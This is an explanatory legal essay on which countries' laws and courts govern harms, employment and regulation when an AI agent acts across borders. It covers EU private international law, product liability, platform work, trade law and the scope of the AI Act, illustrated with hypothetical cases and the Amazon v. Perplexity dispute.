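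If no commission is paid, the shop should win under the current text unless it has some other link of its own to the agent's supplier or to Austria. If an agent's visit were enough for Austrian protection to apply, a furniture shop in Ohio would have to know the consumer law of every country from which an agent might arrive. One could still argue for Austrian protection because the client may not have realised that she was buying abroad, and the Court has recognised that the internet makes consumers more vulnerable. But the Court has also held that their protection is not absolute.

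The client may still have a claim against the Toronto company, which does direct its business to Austria. She can sue it in Vienna for failing to warn her before spending €900 at a shop against which she had almost no remedy. Whether it owed her a warning depends on what she asked for and what the company promised. The company could avoid most such disputes by having the agent show clients the seller's country and return terms before it pays.

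## Liability for harm to clients and third parties

Consumer law protects the Vienna client because she has a contract with the Toronto company. The guesthouse in Poland has no such contract, and even the client may do better with a claim that doesn't depend on the terms she accepted. Such claims fall under tort law, or the law of non-contractual obligations in EU terminology.

### The place of damage

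The general rule in Article 4 of the European Union's Rome II regulation applies "the law of the country in which the damage occurs", regardless of where the person responsible acted. A mistake by an engineer in Toronto that injures someone in Vienna therefore falls under Austrian law. The rule can also select the law of a country outside the EU.

Damage here means only the direct harm. In *Lazar* (C-350/14, 2015), a woman died in a road accident in Italy and a relative in Romania claimed for his own loss. The Court of Justice treated his loss as an indirect consequence of the accident, so Italian law governed his claim too. Likewise, if the Vienna client falls ill at home and loses a commission in Zurich as a result, Austrian law applies.

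Article 4 has two exceptions. If the injured person and the person responsible live in the same country, that country's law applies, so Austrian law governs a collision between two Austrian residents on an Italian ski slope. A court can also apply the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the wrong, for example because the two sides already had a contract linked to that country.

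The applicable law determines who is liable, for which losses and for how much. A defendant can still ask the court to take account of the safety rules in force where it acted. The Toronto company could show that it followed Canadian practice, but an Austrian judge would treat this as one fact among others and would not have to excuse the company.

### Products, defamation and privacy

Article 5 of Rome II has a separate rule for damage caused by products. Unless both sides live in the same country, the court takes the first of these countries in which the maker marketed the product:

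1. the country where the injured person habitually lives
2. the country where she acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred

A maker that could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in the selected country can rely on its own country's law instead.

Articles 4 and 5 can lead to different laws when people travel. If the Vienna client takes the wrong dose on holiday in Italy, Article 4 points to Italian law, while Article 5 points to Austrian law as long as the company markets its agent in Austria. If the company had sold the agent only in Canada and she had subscribed through a cousin in Ontario, Ontario law would probably apply under Article 5, because she acquired the agent in a country where the company marketed it.

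Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy because EU lawmakers could not agree on a rule for the press, so each country uses its own conflict rules. If the agent also emailed the guesthouse's guests that the owner had been arrested for fraud, Polish conflict rules would let her choose between the law of the country where the event happened and the law of the country where its effects appeared. A court in another member state might not give her that choice. Her claims over the cancellations and the email could therefore fall under different rules, even though the same agent was responsible for both on the same afternoon.

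### The state with the most significant relationship

Most American states once applied the law of the place of injury to every tort, and several still do. The most common approach now comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under this approach, a court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties. It considers where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. It weighs these connections in light of the policies behind the competing laws instead of counting them.

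For personal injury, a court starts from the law of the state of injury and applies another state's law only if that state has a stronger connection. New Jersey's highest court adopted this approach in *P.V. v. Camp Jaycee* (2008). A New Jersey charity ran a summer camp in Pennsylvania, where someone sexually assaulted a young woman with Down syndrome. New Jersey law gave charities immunity from such suits, while Pennsylvania law did not. Both sides were from New Jersey, but the court applied Pennsylvania law and let the claim proceed. Under Rome II, New Jersey law would normally have applied because both sides were from there, and the charity would have won.

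If the agent gives the New Jersey client a wrong dose at home, the place of injury and his residence both favor New Jersey law. The company could cite its conduct in Ontario and the contract's choice of Ontario law, but a clause that covers only "this contract" often does not extend to a tort.

### Where to bring the claim

EU rules give an injured person more choice over where to sue than over which law applies. She can sue in the defendant's home country or, under Article 7(2) of Brussels I bis, in "the place where the harmful event occurred". The Court of Justice held in *Bier* (21/76, 1976) that this phrase covers both the place of the act and the place of the damage, and that the claimant may choose between them. In that case, a Dutch plant nursery blamed a French mine for discharging salt into the Rhine.

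The place where the damage occurs and the place of the event that causes it can both be outside the injured person's home country. In *Kainz* (C-45/13, 2014), a man from Salzburg bought a bicycle in Austria, and its front fork gave way while he was riding in Germany. He argued that the event that caused the damage was the sale in Austria. The Court held that, for a defective product, that event is the manufacture. The bicycle had been made in Germany, where the accident also happened, so the rule now in Article 7(2) did not allow him to sue in Austria.

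Purely financial losses are harder to locate, because a person can suffer them wherever she keeps her money. In *Kronhofer* (C-168/02, 2004), German advisers persuaded an Austrian investor by telephone to send money to Germany, where he lost most of it on share options. The EU Court of Justice refused to treat his home as the place of damage merely because his finances were centred there. The Court has since been reluctant to rely on the location of a bank account alone.

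Article 7(2) applies only to defendants based in a member state, so the guesthouse must rely on national rules to sue a company in Toronto. Polish procedural law lets Polish courts hear claims over non-contractual obligations that arose in Poland, which should include the guesthouse's claim. Other countries may instead require, for example, that the defendant have assets on their territory.

The same national difference affects a claim against the American developer of the agent's model. The Vienna client has no contract with the developer, so she can't use the consumer rules against it. She would have to find an Austrian rule that covers the developer or sue in the United States.

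### The new Product Liability Directive

Until now, a 1985 EU directive has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers have disagreed for decades over whether it covers software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it, and the preamble to the agreed text extends no-fault liability to "all movables, including software" (Council of the European Union, 2024). The preamble names AI systems and covers software that people use through the cloud, so the Toronto company cannot avoid liability by arguing that its client never installed anything. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is not covered.

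Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses:

| Loss caused by the agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The client's injury, with the cost of treatment and lost earnings | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Family photographs that the agent deletes from her computer | Yes, as a loss of private data |
| A machine that she uses only for work | No |
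| A guesthouse's booking records | No, because it uses them for business |
| Income a guesthouse loses through cancelled bookings | No, because the loss does not follow from any harm in the rows marked "yes" |

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows they are likely. A supplier cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

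According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue for older ones. This division is hard to apply to an agent that changes constantly, because the preamble treats a substantial modification, including one made by a software update or by continuous learning, as a new release. A client injured in 2027 by an agent launched in 2025 would therefore want to show that the company had substantially changed it in between. Replacing the underlying model would probably be enough, while fixing a few errors would not.

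If a member state misses the deadline, the injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. A judge would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Who answers inside the EU for a foreign maker

The drafters wanted an injured person to have someone to sue within the EU. A maker outside the EU remains liable, and so does the maker of a defective component, such as the American language model inside the Toronto company's agent. The directive then adds others:

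- the importer, meaning whoever places the foreign product on the EU market
- the authorised representative, meaning someone in the EU whom the maker has appointed in writing to carry out certain tasks for it
- a fulfilment service, which stores, packs or sends the product, if neither of the others exists

This system fits an AI agent less well than a physical product such as a toaster. The Toronto company sells directly to clients over the internet, so it may have no importer, and buying a subscription for herself doesn't make a client an importer. Nobody stores or packs the agent either.

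A distributor is liable if nobody on the list is in the EU and the distributor fails to name such a person, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The same applies to an online marketplace, such as an app store, if an average consumer would think that the store or someone under its control was providing the product. A store that only lists the Toronto company's agent under the company's name would probably not be liable. The client's only defendant may therefore be in Canada, which is the problem this part of the directive was meant to solve.

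The client would have a defendant closer to home in two cases. If the agent's dosing function is a medical device, EU law already requires a foreign maker to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who would be liable. If the company sells through an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary is probably the importer. Moving the contract to Dublin does not protect the parent from this claim, because the parent remains liable as the maker even without a contract with the client.

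### The €4,000 injury

The Vienna client can sue the company in Austria. In *Reliantco* (C-500/18, 2020), the Court of Justice held that a consumer may use the jurisdiction rules for consumer contracts to bring a tort claim that is inseparable from the contract. A claim over advice she received as a subscriber should meet that test. If she claims for a defective product, Article 5 of Rome II selects Austrian law, because she lives in Austria and the company markets the agent there. The company might argue that the contract connects the dispute more closely with Ontario, but it would have to show that the closer connection is manifest. The choice-of-law clause cannot remove her contractual protection, and an Austrian judge is unlikely to let it remove her protection in tort.

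Her main difficulty is showing that wrong advice is a defect in a product. The Court considered a similar question in *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20, 2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service, separate from the printed paper.

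The new directive keeps part of this distinction. Its preamble states that information is not a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. The Toronto company would argue that a dose is information whether a columnist or a computer writes it.

The client has the better argument, at least if the agent worked out the dose from her age and medical records. The software produced the dose itself, much as a faulty insulin pump calculates the wrong amount, whereas the paper of a newspaper only carries the advice printed on it. If courts treated every wrong output as mere information, the directive's coverage of AI systems would mean little for those that produce text. Her argument is weaker if the agent only repeated an error from a medical website. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

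A federal court in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had talked at length with chatbots. The court let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

The second route is negligence under Austrian law outside the directive. Section 1300 of the Austrian civil code makes experts liable for harmful advice that they carelessly give for reward in their field. The provision concerns advice itself, so it avoids the problem in *KRONE-Verlag*. She would have to show that a company selling a general-purpose agent for €30 a month held itself out as an expert, which depends partly on how it advertised. If she can prove that the company broke Austria's medical licensing law, she could argue that the law exists to prevent injuries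 like hers, which would make fault easier to establish.

She could plead the same carelessness as a breach of contract. Austrian law then generally requires the company to prove that it was not at fault, and a term excluding liability for a consumer's personal injury is void.

A product liability claim suits a client who cannot find out what went wrong inside the agent, while a negligence or contract claim suits one whose agent passed on somebody else's mistake. She can bring all these claims together in Vienna. Whichever claim she brings, the company can argue that she should have read the packet, and a court that agrees may reduce her damages. A medical expert and a software expert could easily cost more than the €4,000, so the presumptions in the new directive may help her more than not having to prove fault.

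### The guesthouse's €20,000

Suppose the agent, while looking for a room for the Vienna client, opened the guesthouse's online calendar and cancelled a summer's bookings, mistaking them for a draft. The owner can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because she lost only business income and business data, with no injury or physical damage. If she runs the guesthouse through a company, the company can't claim under the directive at all.

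Article 4 of Rome II therefore applies. The rooms stood empty in Poland, so Polish law governs the claim, whether the owner sues the client or the Toronto company. A defendant could argue that the loss occurred where the calendar was stored, perhaps in the Netherlands. This should fail because the owner lost guests in Poland, and where her data was stored was incidental. *Kronhofer* does not help the defendants either, since she relies on where she does business, not just on where her bank account is.

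The choice of Polish law could decide the case. Many legal systems restrict compensation for purely financial loss outside contract. Austrian law allows it only in limited situations, and Canadian law is also restrictive. In *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected, by five votes to four, a negligence claim by sandwich shops that lost sales after their meat supplier recalled products because of a listeria outbreak. Article 415 of the Polish civil code is broader. It requires anyone who causes damage through fault to repair it, and the code counts lost profits as damage.

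The owner still has to prove fault. She could argue that the company let its agent delete other people's records without asking anyone to confirm. The company could reply that her calendar let a stranger cancel bookings, and a Polish court can reduce the damages if she contributed to the loss. The court would also deduct what she earned, or could have earned, by renting out the rooms again.

Polish law makes businesses set in motion by natural forces, such as electricity, liable without fault. The provision is aimed at factories and railways. Extending it to an AI company because the company runs on electricity would be ambitious, since almost every office does too.

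In September 2022, alongside the product rules, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants like the owner with proof. It would have left each country's fault-based liability in place but let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Businesses could have used it as well as individuals. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The owner therefore depends on ordinary Polish rules of evidence. The directive would not have changed which law applies to her claim or which courts can hear it.

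She has to decide whom to sue:

| | The client in Vienna | The company in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Poland, as the place of damage, or Austria | Poland, under Polish national rules, or Ontario |
| Applicable law | Polish | Polish in a Polish court, and probably in Ontario |
| Main difficulty | Proving that she was at fault | Collecting the money in Canada |

The client is easier to sue. Her status as a consumer does not protect her from a suit in Poland, because she has no contract with the guesthouse, and a Polish judgment takes effect in Austria under EU rules. But the claim against her is weak, because she asked for a room and not for any cancellations. Under Article 429 of the Polish code, someone who entrusts a task to a professional is not liable for the damage the professional causes. The provision was written for tasks given to people, but the client can plausibly argue that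 she entrusted the search to the Toronto company. The claim would be stronger if she had ignored a warning or told the agent to bypass the booking system's controls. Any liability insurance she has would then matter more to the owner than her savings.

The company had more control over the agent, and the claim against it is stronger. If the owner sues in Toronto to avoid having to collect a Polish judgment there, Polish law probably still applies. In *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada chose the law of the place of the wrong, and it accepted that when an act in one place has its consequences in another, the consequences may constitute the wrong. The owner would do better to sue the company, in Poland if it has assets in Europe and in Ontario otherwise. Adding the client as a second defendant would make sense only if there were evidence that the client had been careless.

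### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an agent acting on a third party's system is between Amazon and Perplexity, an American AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

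In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop making purchases on Amazon for its users (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later and set it aside on 4 August.

The court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a user asks Perplexity's assistant for a product, it takes screenshots of her browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. On the record before the court, only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges held to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, so it was the user, not Perplexity, who had accessed Amazon's computers. They were also concerned that Amazon's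 reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use such a browser.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In the same post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, against whom Amazon might now have claims. The guesthouse owner's choice between client and supplier raises the same difficulty.

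Contract claims can be expensive for a defendant too. Ropes & Gray describes the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won an important ruling on the hacking statute, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's further attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. In it, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges and relies more on contract law than hacking law. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contacted its own, the main ground of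 the August ruling would no longer fit the facts. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and told customers in a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted.

No one in this case has had to determine which country's law applies. The caption of *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) lists both parties as Delaware companies. Perplexity's main office is in San Francisco, so a California court plainly has jurisdiction over it.

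If the Toronto company had made the assistant, Amazon would first have to establish personal jurisdiction. It could cite the company's paying American users and, for the federal claim, rely on a procedural rule that counts a foreign defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole when no single state's courts have power over it. These arguments would probably succeed. The hacking statute covers access from abroad to computers in the United States. For its tort claims, Amazon would have to show which state or country had the most significant relationship to the harm, and the company would have some reason to argue for Ontario. Even if Amazon won an injunction, an American judge could not send officers to Toronto to enforce it.

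The company's technical design would matter more than its nationality. Its agent runs on rented servers in Ireland, and those servers, rather than the client's browser, contact other websites. Ropes & Gray warns that such a system may lead to a different result under the hacking statute. The servers' location would still be irrelevant, but a court could find that the company itself had accessed Amazon's computers, which would give Amazon less reason to pursue the client.

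## Labour law when an agent replaces, manages or hires people abroad

Which country's labour law applies depends mostly on where people work. An agent can affect workers in another country in three ways. A local employer can use it to do work its staff used to do, a foreign employer can use it to manage staff, or the agent can hire someone itself, as it did with the freelancer in Portugal.

### Replacing local staff

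Suppose a travel firm in Vienna with 60 employees subscribes to the Toronto company's agent and wants to dismiss twelve booking clerks. If it brought in twelve Canadian clerks instead, they would need Austrian work permits, and the firm would have to pay them at least the rate in the Austrian collective agreement. The agent needs no permit because permits control which foreigners may work in a country, and it has no right to a minimum wage because only people can be employees. Trade treaties also have a separate category for people who travel abroad to work, which does not cover software.

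Offshoring has long had a similar effect. Clerks answering Viennese customers from a call centre in Toronto would not need Austrian permits either, and Austrian wage rules would generally not cover them. But they would be entitled to Ontario's minimum wage, and no country sets one for software.

The travel firm keeps its own duties as an employer, under the law of the place where the clerks work:

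- Under the EU's Collective Redundancies Directive (98/59), it must consult the clerks' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals. For a firm of this size, the duty starts at ten dismissals within 30 days.
- Austrian law requires it to notify the public employment service at least 30 days before it gives notice to the clerks. Otherwise the dismissals are void.
- If the firm has a works council, it must also consult the council on major automation. The council can press for a social plan, which might include extra severance pay.

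The EU duty to consult applies even if a parent company abroad made the decision. The Toronto company owes the clerks nothing, because it never employed them.

Consultation does not give the clerks a veto. The firm can also stay below the thresholds by dismissing three clerks every few months, or by not replacing those who leave. The clerks also cannot expect to move to the new supplier with their work. Under EU law, staff sometimes transfer to a contractor that takes over their activity, but in *Süzen* (C-13/95, 1997) the Court of Justice held that a change of contractor alone is not enough. The new contractor must also take over significant assets or a major part of the staff, and a supplier that brings only software probably does neither.

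American states also regulate the local employer. In New Jersey, an employer with at least 100 staff that dismisses 50 or more must give 90 days' notice and a week's pay for each year of service. Chen (2025) notes in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* that many companies do not disclose whether AI is a reason for their job cuts, and that New York has begun to require more openness about this under its layoff-notice law.

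### Managing staff from another country

Suppose the Toronto company employs a support worker in Porto under a contract that specifies Ontario law. Its agent sets her shifts, scores her replies to customers and eventually sends her a dismissal notice.

Article 8 of Rome I protects employees much as Article 6 protects consumers. A choice of law cannot take away the mandatory protection of the law that would otherwise apply, which is normally the law of the country where, or from which, the employee habitually works. The support worker therefore keeps Portuguese protection, including the constitutional ban on dismissal without just cause. She can also rely on Ontario law on any point where it is more generous. Her manager's location does not matter, whether the manager is a person in Toronto or software in Ireland.

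Several rules deal with people who move around:

- If an employee works in several countries, the Court of Justice looks for the one in which, or from which, he does most of his work. It decided this in *Koelzsch* (C-29/10, 2011), about an international lorry driver.
- A temporary posting abroad does not change the habitual place of work.
- If there is no habitual place, the law of the country of the business that engaged the employee applies. Rented servers should not count as a place of business, even if the agent running on them did the recruiting.
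- A court can apply the law of another country with a closer connection to the contract. In *Schlecker* (C-64/12, 2013), the Court accepted that this was possible even for a manager who had worked in the Netherlands for over eleven years for a German company. It pointed to where an employee pays tax and social security contributions.

Article 9, on overriding mandatory provisions, matters most when Portuguese law does not govern the contract. If an employee from Toronto works in Porto for four months, Ontario law still governs her contract, but a Portuguese court can apply Portugal's own overriding rules, probably including those on workplace safety. Courts elsewhere have less freedom to apply Portugal's rules. In *Nikiforidis* (C-135/15, 2016), a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg objected to pay cuts that Greece had imposed during its debt crisis. The Court of Justice held that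 German judges could not apply the Greek laws imposing the cuts as legal rules, but could take them into account as facts if German law allowed it.

Like a consumer, the support worker can also sue at home, whatever her contract provides. Article 21 of Brussels I bis lets her bring a claim in the courts of the place where she habitually works, even if her employer is outside the EU.

The company cannot defend the dismissal by arguing that the agent made the decision, because the company delegated that decision to it. Portugal's labour code also requires employers to tell staff about the criteria behind algorithms that affect their jobs. The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that manage workers.

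### Marketplaces where agents hire people

The best-known service through which agents hire people is RentAHuman, which a San Francisco start-up launched in February 2026. An agent can search profiles, post a task, choose a worker and pay them. The home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries, with payments held in escrow. The start-up also mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat in *RentAHuman*, its page on the website of its investor, Y Combinator.

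There is much less evidence of paid work. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing in that time. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the tasks on public display on 31 May 2026. Of 779 listings, 676 were labelled as coming from a human requester and only 72 as coming from an agent or bot. The agent listings came from just 20 displayed names, and the labels are unreliable because users or the platforms assign them. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Two rival sites had only one listing between them.

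Almost half of the listings required the worker to do something in the physical world, and 31% called for proof of identity. YeckehZaare studied only the listings, so the study does not show how many people did the work or got paid.

Some workers cannot take part at all. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer reports learning during registration that paid tasks were not available in Iran.

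### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, is the main European law on people who find work through apps. It applies to digital labour platforms that organise work done in the EU, "irrespective of their place of establishment or of the law otherwise applicable". A platform in Toronto or San Francisco therefore cannot avoid it by choosing Ontario or California law.

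A digital labour platform is a service that meets four conditions:

1. The platform provides the service at least partly online.
2. It does so at the request of whoever receives the service.
3. The service includes organising paid work by individuals as "a necessary and essential component".
4. It uses automated systems to monitor the workers or to take or support decisions about them.

The worker must also have a contract with the platform or with an intermediary, such as a subcontractor. According to the preamble, a site that only displays advertisements or lists available people is not a labour platform.

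Article 5 presumes that a worker is the platform's employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026 and does not apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to apply it there.

Other articles bar platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to infer their health or trade union membership. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker or close their account. These protections also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. A platform must consult employees' representatives before making major changes to the systems, and must declare its employees' work to the authorities of the country where they do it.

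The deadline for putting the directive into national law was 2 December 2026. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, though a few other countries, including Malta and Sweden, already have laws covering part of the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour law. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

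As with the Product Liability Directive, a worker generally can't sue a private company until his country passes its own law, but he may have other protection. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

Even after all 27 EU countries have implemented the Platform Work Directive, the same job may count as employment in one and self-employment in another, because the directive leaves the definition of employment to national law. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticises the directive for giving no useful guidance on what the presumption should contain.

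### The €300 job in Portugal

If the freelancer's job is to translate a leaflet, the way the Toronto company's agent finds him determines whether the company is a platform or an employer.

| How the agent finds the freelancer | Who contracts with him for the work | Position of the Toronto company |
|---|---|---|
| It emails him through his own website | The client in Vienna | Neither platform nor employer |
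| It books him through an independent freelance marketplace | Usually the client | Neither, though the marketplace may be a platform |
| It picks him from a pool of freelancers who have signed up with the company | The company, at least for membership of the pool | Probably a platform, and an employer if it directs and controls him |

The example so far assumes the arrangement in the top row. The freelancer has no contract with the company, so his work is not platform work under the directive. He is an independent translator with a customer in Austria, and Portuguese contract law protects his right to the €300.

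If the company runs its own pool, it could still argue that finding people is a minor feature of a general-purpose agent, not a necessary and essential component. That argument would be plausible if the agent hired someone once in a thousand tasks, but weak if the company advertised a service called "send a person", because organising work would be the whole purpose of that service.

Being a platform does not make the company his employer. One leaflet, translated at home at a price he accepted, is poor evidence of control. The evidence would be stronger if he worked for the pool every week, the agent fixed his pay and deadlines, and the company offered him less work whenever he refused a job. Portugal was not one of the four countries that met the deadline, but its labour code has had its own presumption of employment for platform work since 2023, based on similar signs of control. If he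 were an employee, Article 8 of Rome I would give him Portuguese rights whatever law the pool's terms chose. Paid leave and protection from dismissal would be worth more to him than the minimum wage, since €300 for a leaflet probably exceeds it.

The JURIST article argues that the case for treating a worker as an employee grows stronger the more exactly an algorithm specifies the task, since a machine leaves the worker little room for judgment. This goes a little too far, because a customer who orders a three-page translation by Friday, in a particular font, has specified the task exactly without becoming an employer. It matters more whether the agent supervises the worker during the job and whether the worker can refuse the next one without a penalty.

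RentAHuman is harder to classify. It provides the marketplace and handles payment, which suggests it is more than a noticeboard. But the software that chooses a worker and judges the result may belong to the customer, while the directive's drafters assumed that the platform or its contractor would run such systems. If the marketplace itself doesn't monitor workers or make automated decisions about them, it may fall outside the directive even though an algorithm manages every job on it. Courts could avoid this result by asking whether the service as a whole involves automated decisions, whoever makes them. The text allows that reading, but no court has ruled on it.

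The client could also become the freelancer's employer if her agent directed him for months. The directive's presumption of employment applies only to his relationship with a platform, so he would have to rely on the ordinary Portuguese test to show that she employed him.

Outside the EU, no comparable rule covers work regardless of where the platform is based. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work in 2026, but the treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it.

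### Trade law and jobs lost to imported AI

None of these rules lets Austria slow the arrival of a foreign agent on the ground that it is replacing too many clerks. Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, argues that trade law offers no suitable tool either. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on safeguards let a country temporarily restrict imported goods during a sudden surge. There is no general equivalent for services. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) calls for negotiations on one, but the members have never agreed on it.

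Trade commitments that countries made before AI agents existed may also cover the services those agents provide. In a dispute over online gambling, a WTO panel held that a commitment to open a service sector to cross-border supply covers every means of delivery unless the country specified otherwise. By that reasoning, a country that opened its market to foreign translation agencies in the 1990s may have opened it to translation software too.

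The rules for goods also fit job losses poorly. Authorities must consider the state of a whole industry, including its sales, profits and employment. A travel firm that replaces its clerks with an AI agent may become more profitable, in which case its industry has suffered no serious injury even though the clerks have lost their jobs.

Chen proposes three main changes:

- WTO members should agree that AI which replaces workers and AI which assists them are not "like" services, so that a country could treat them differently.
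- They should create a special AI safeguard for goods and services, under which actual or threatened job losses would be enough to justify temporary restrictions across several sectors.
- Subsidy rules should allow support for retraining and for AI that assists workers, and restrict support for AI that replaces them.

The strongest objection, which Chen considers, is that domestic policy is enough. An Austrian-made agent would replace the clerks just as one from Toronto would, so restricting imports would protect Austrian AI companies more than Austrian clerks. Austria could instead tax automation, pay for retraining or require longer notice, wherever the software was made. Chen replies that such measures are necessary but not sufficient, because most countries import their AI and their governments will turn to trade restrictions under pressure. Chen would rather allow restrictions with time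 limits and a test based on job losses than have governments ignore the rules.

This reply is a good argument for preparing the WTO for such restrictions, but it does not show that they would help workers. The proposed distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them is also hard to apply at a border, since the same agent may replace a clerk in one office and help one in another. Chen concedes that telling the two apart will sometimes be infeasible. The case for reform is stronger where a country wants to keep human staff in a particular service, such as a crisis line, and would apply the rule equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. Such a rule is not protectionist, but it could still conflict with an earlier commitment to open the sector.

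## AI and data protection laws that reach foreign suppliers

Laws on AI and personal data usually specify which foreign companies they cover. An Austrian official can apply Article 2 of the EU's AI Act to determine whether the Act binds the Toronto company, without using private international law. Because each legislature sets its own test, the same agent can fall under one country's law and outside another's.

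### Whom the AI Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model) cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this as deliberate, because a definition based on function does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

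The Act calls a company that develops a system and offers it under its own name a provider. Anyone who uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes, is a deployer. The Toronto company is therefore the provider of the agent, and the American developer is the provider of the model inside it. Article 2(1) covers seven groups:

| Point | Whom it covers | In the example |
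|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | The Toronto company and probably the American developer |
| (b) | Deployers in the EU | A travel firm in Vienna that uses the agent at work, but not the client, whose use is personal |
| (c) | Providers and deployers outside the EU, if the system's output "is used in the Union" | The company, when its agent acts in the EU for clients elsewhere |
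| (d) | Importers and distributors | An Irish subsidiary that sells the agent under the Toronto company's brand |
| (e) | Manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product, under their own name | Nobody |
| (f) | Representatives of foreign providers | Anyone the company appoints |
| (g) | Affected people in the EU | The client, the freelancer and the guesthouse owner |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended much of the Act in July but did not change this list.

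Point (a) alone covers the service to the Vienna client. Under EU product rules that also apply to AI systems, an online offer counts as a sale on the EU market if the seller directs its activities to a member state. This test is close to the one in *Pammer*, so the facts that let the client sue in Vienna would also bring the company under the Act.

The developer cannot always avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in Europe. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the ban is clear and the Toronto company sells an agent there anyway, the company counts as the provider of the model as well as the agent. It would then have a second set of obligations, even though it only rents the model.

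### When a foreign system's output is "used in the Union"

Point (c) covers companies that have never sold anything in the EU. For example, a bank in Vienna could send its customers' files to a contractor in Toronto, whose AI system scores them for credit and returns only the scores. Nobody has sold or run the system in the EU, yet people in Vienna could be refused loans because of it. According to Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to prevent companies from escaping the Act this way and to protect people in the EU.

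*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the article covers output that "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose a client in Toronto asks the agent to plan a menu and forwards it to a cousin in Lisbon, who cooks from it. The Act would cover the company under the article's literal wording but not under the recital's. A recital cannot override an article, so the literal reading is formally stronger, even though its result is odd.

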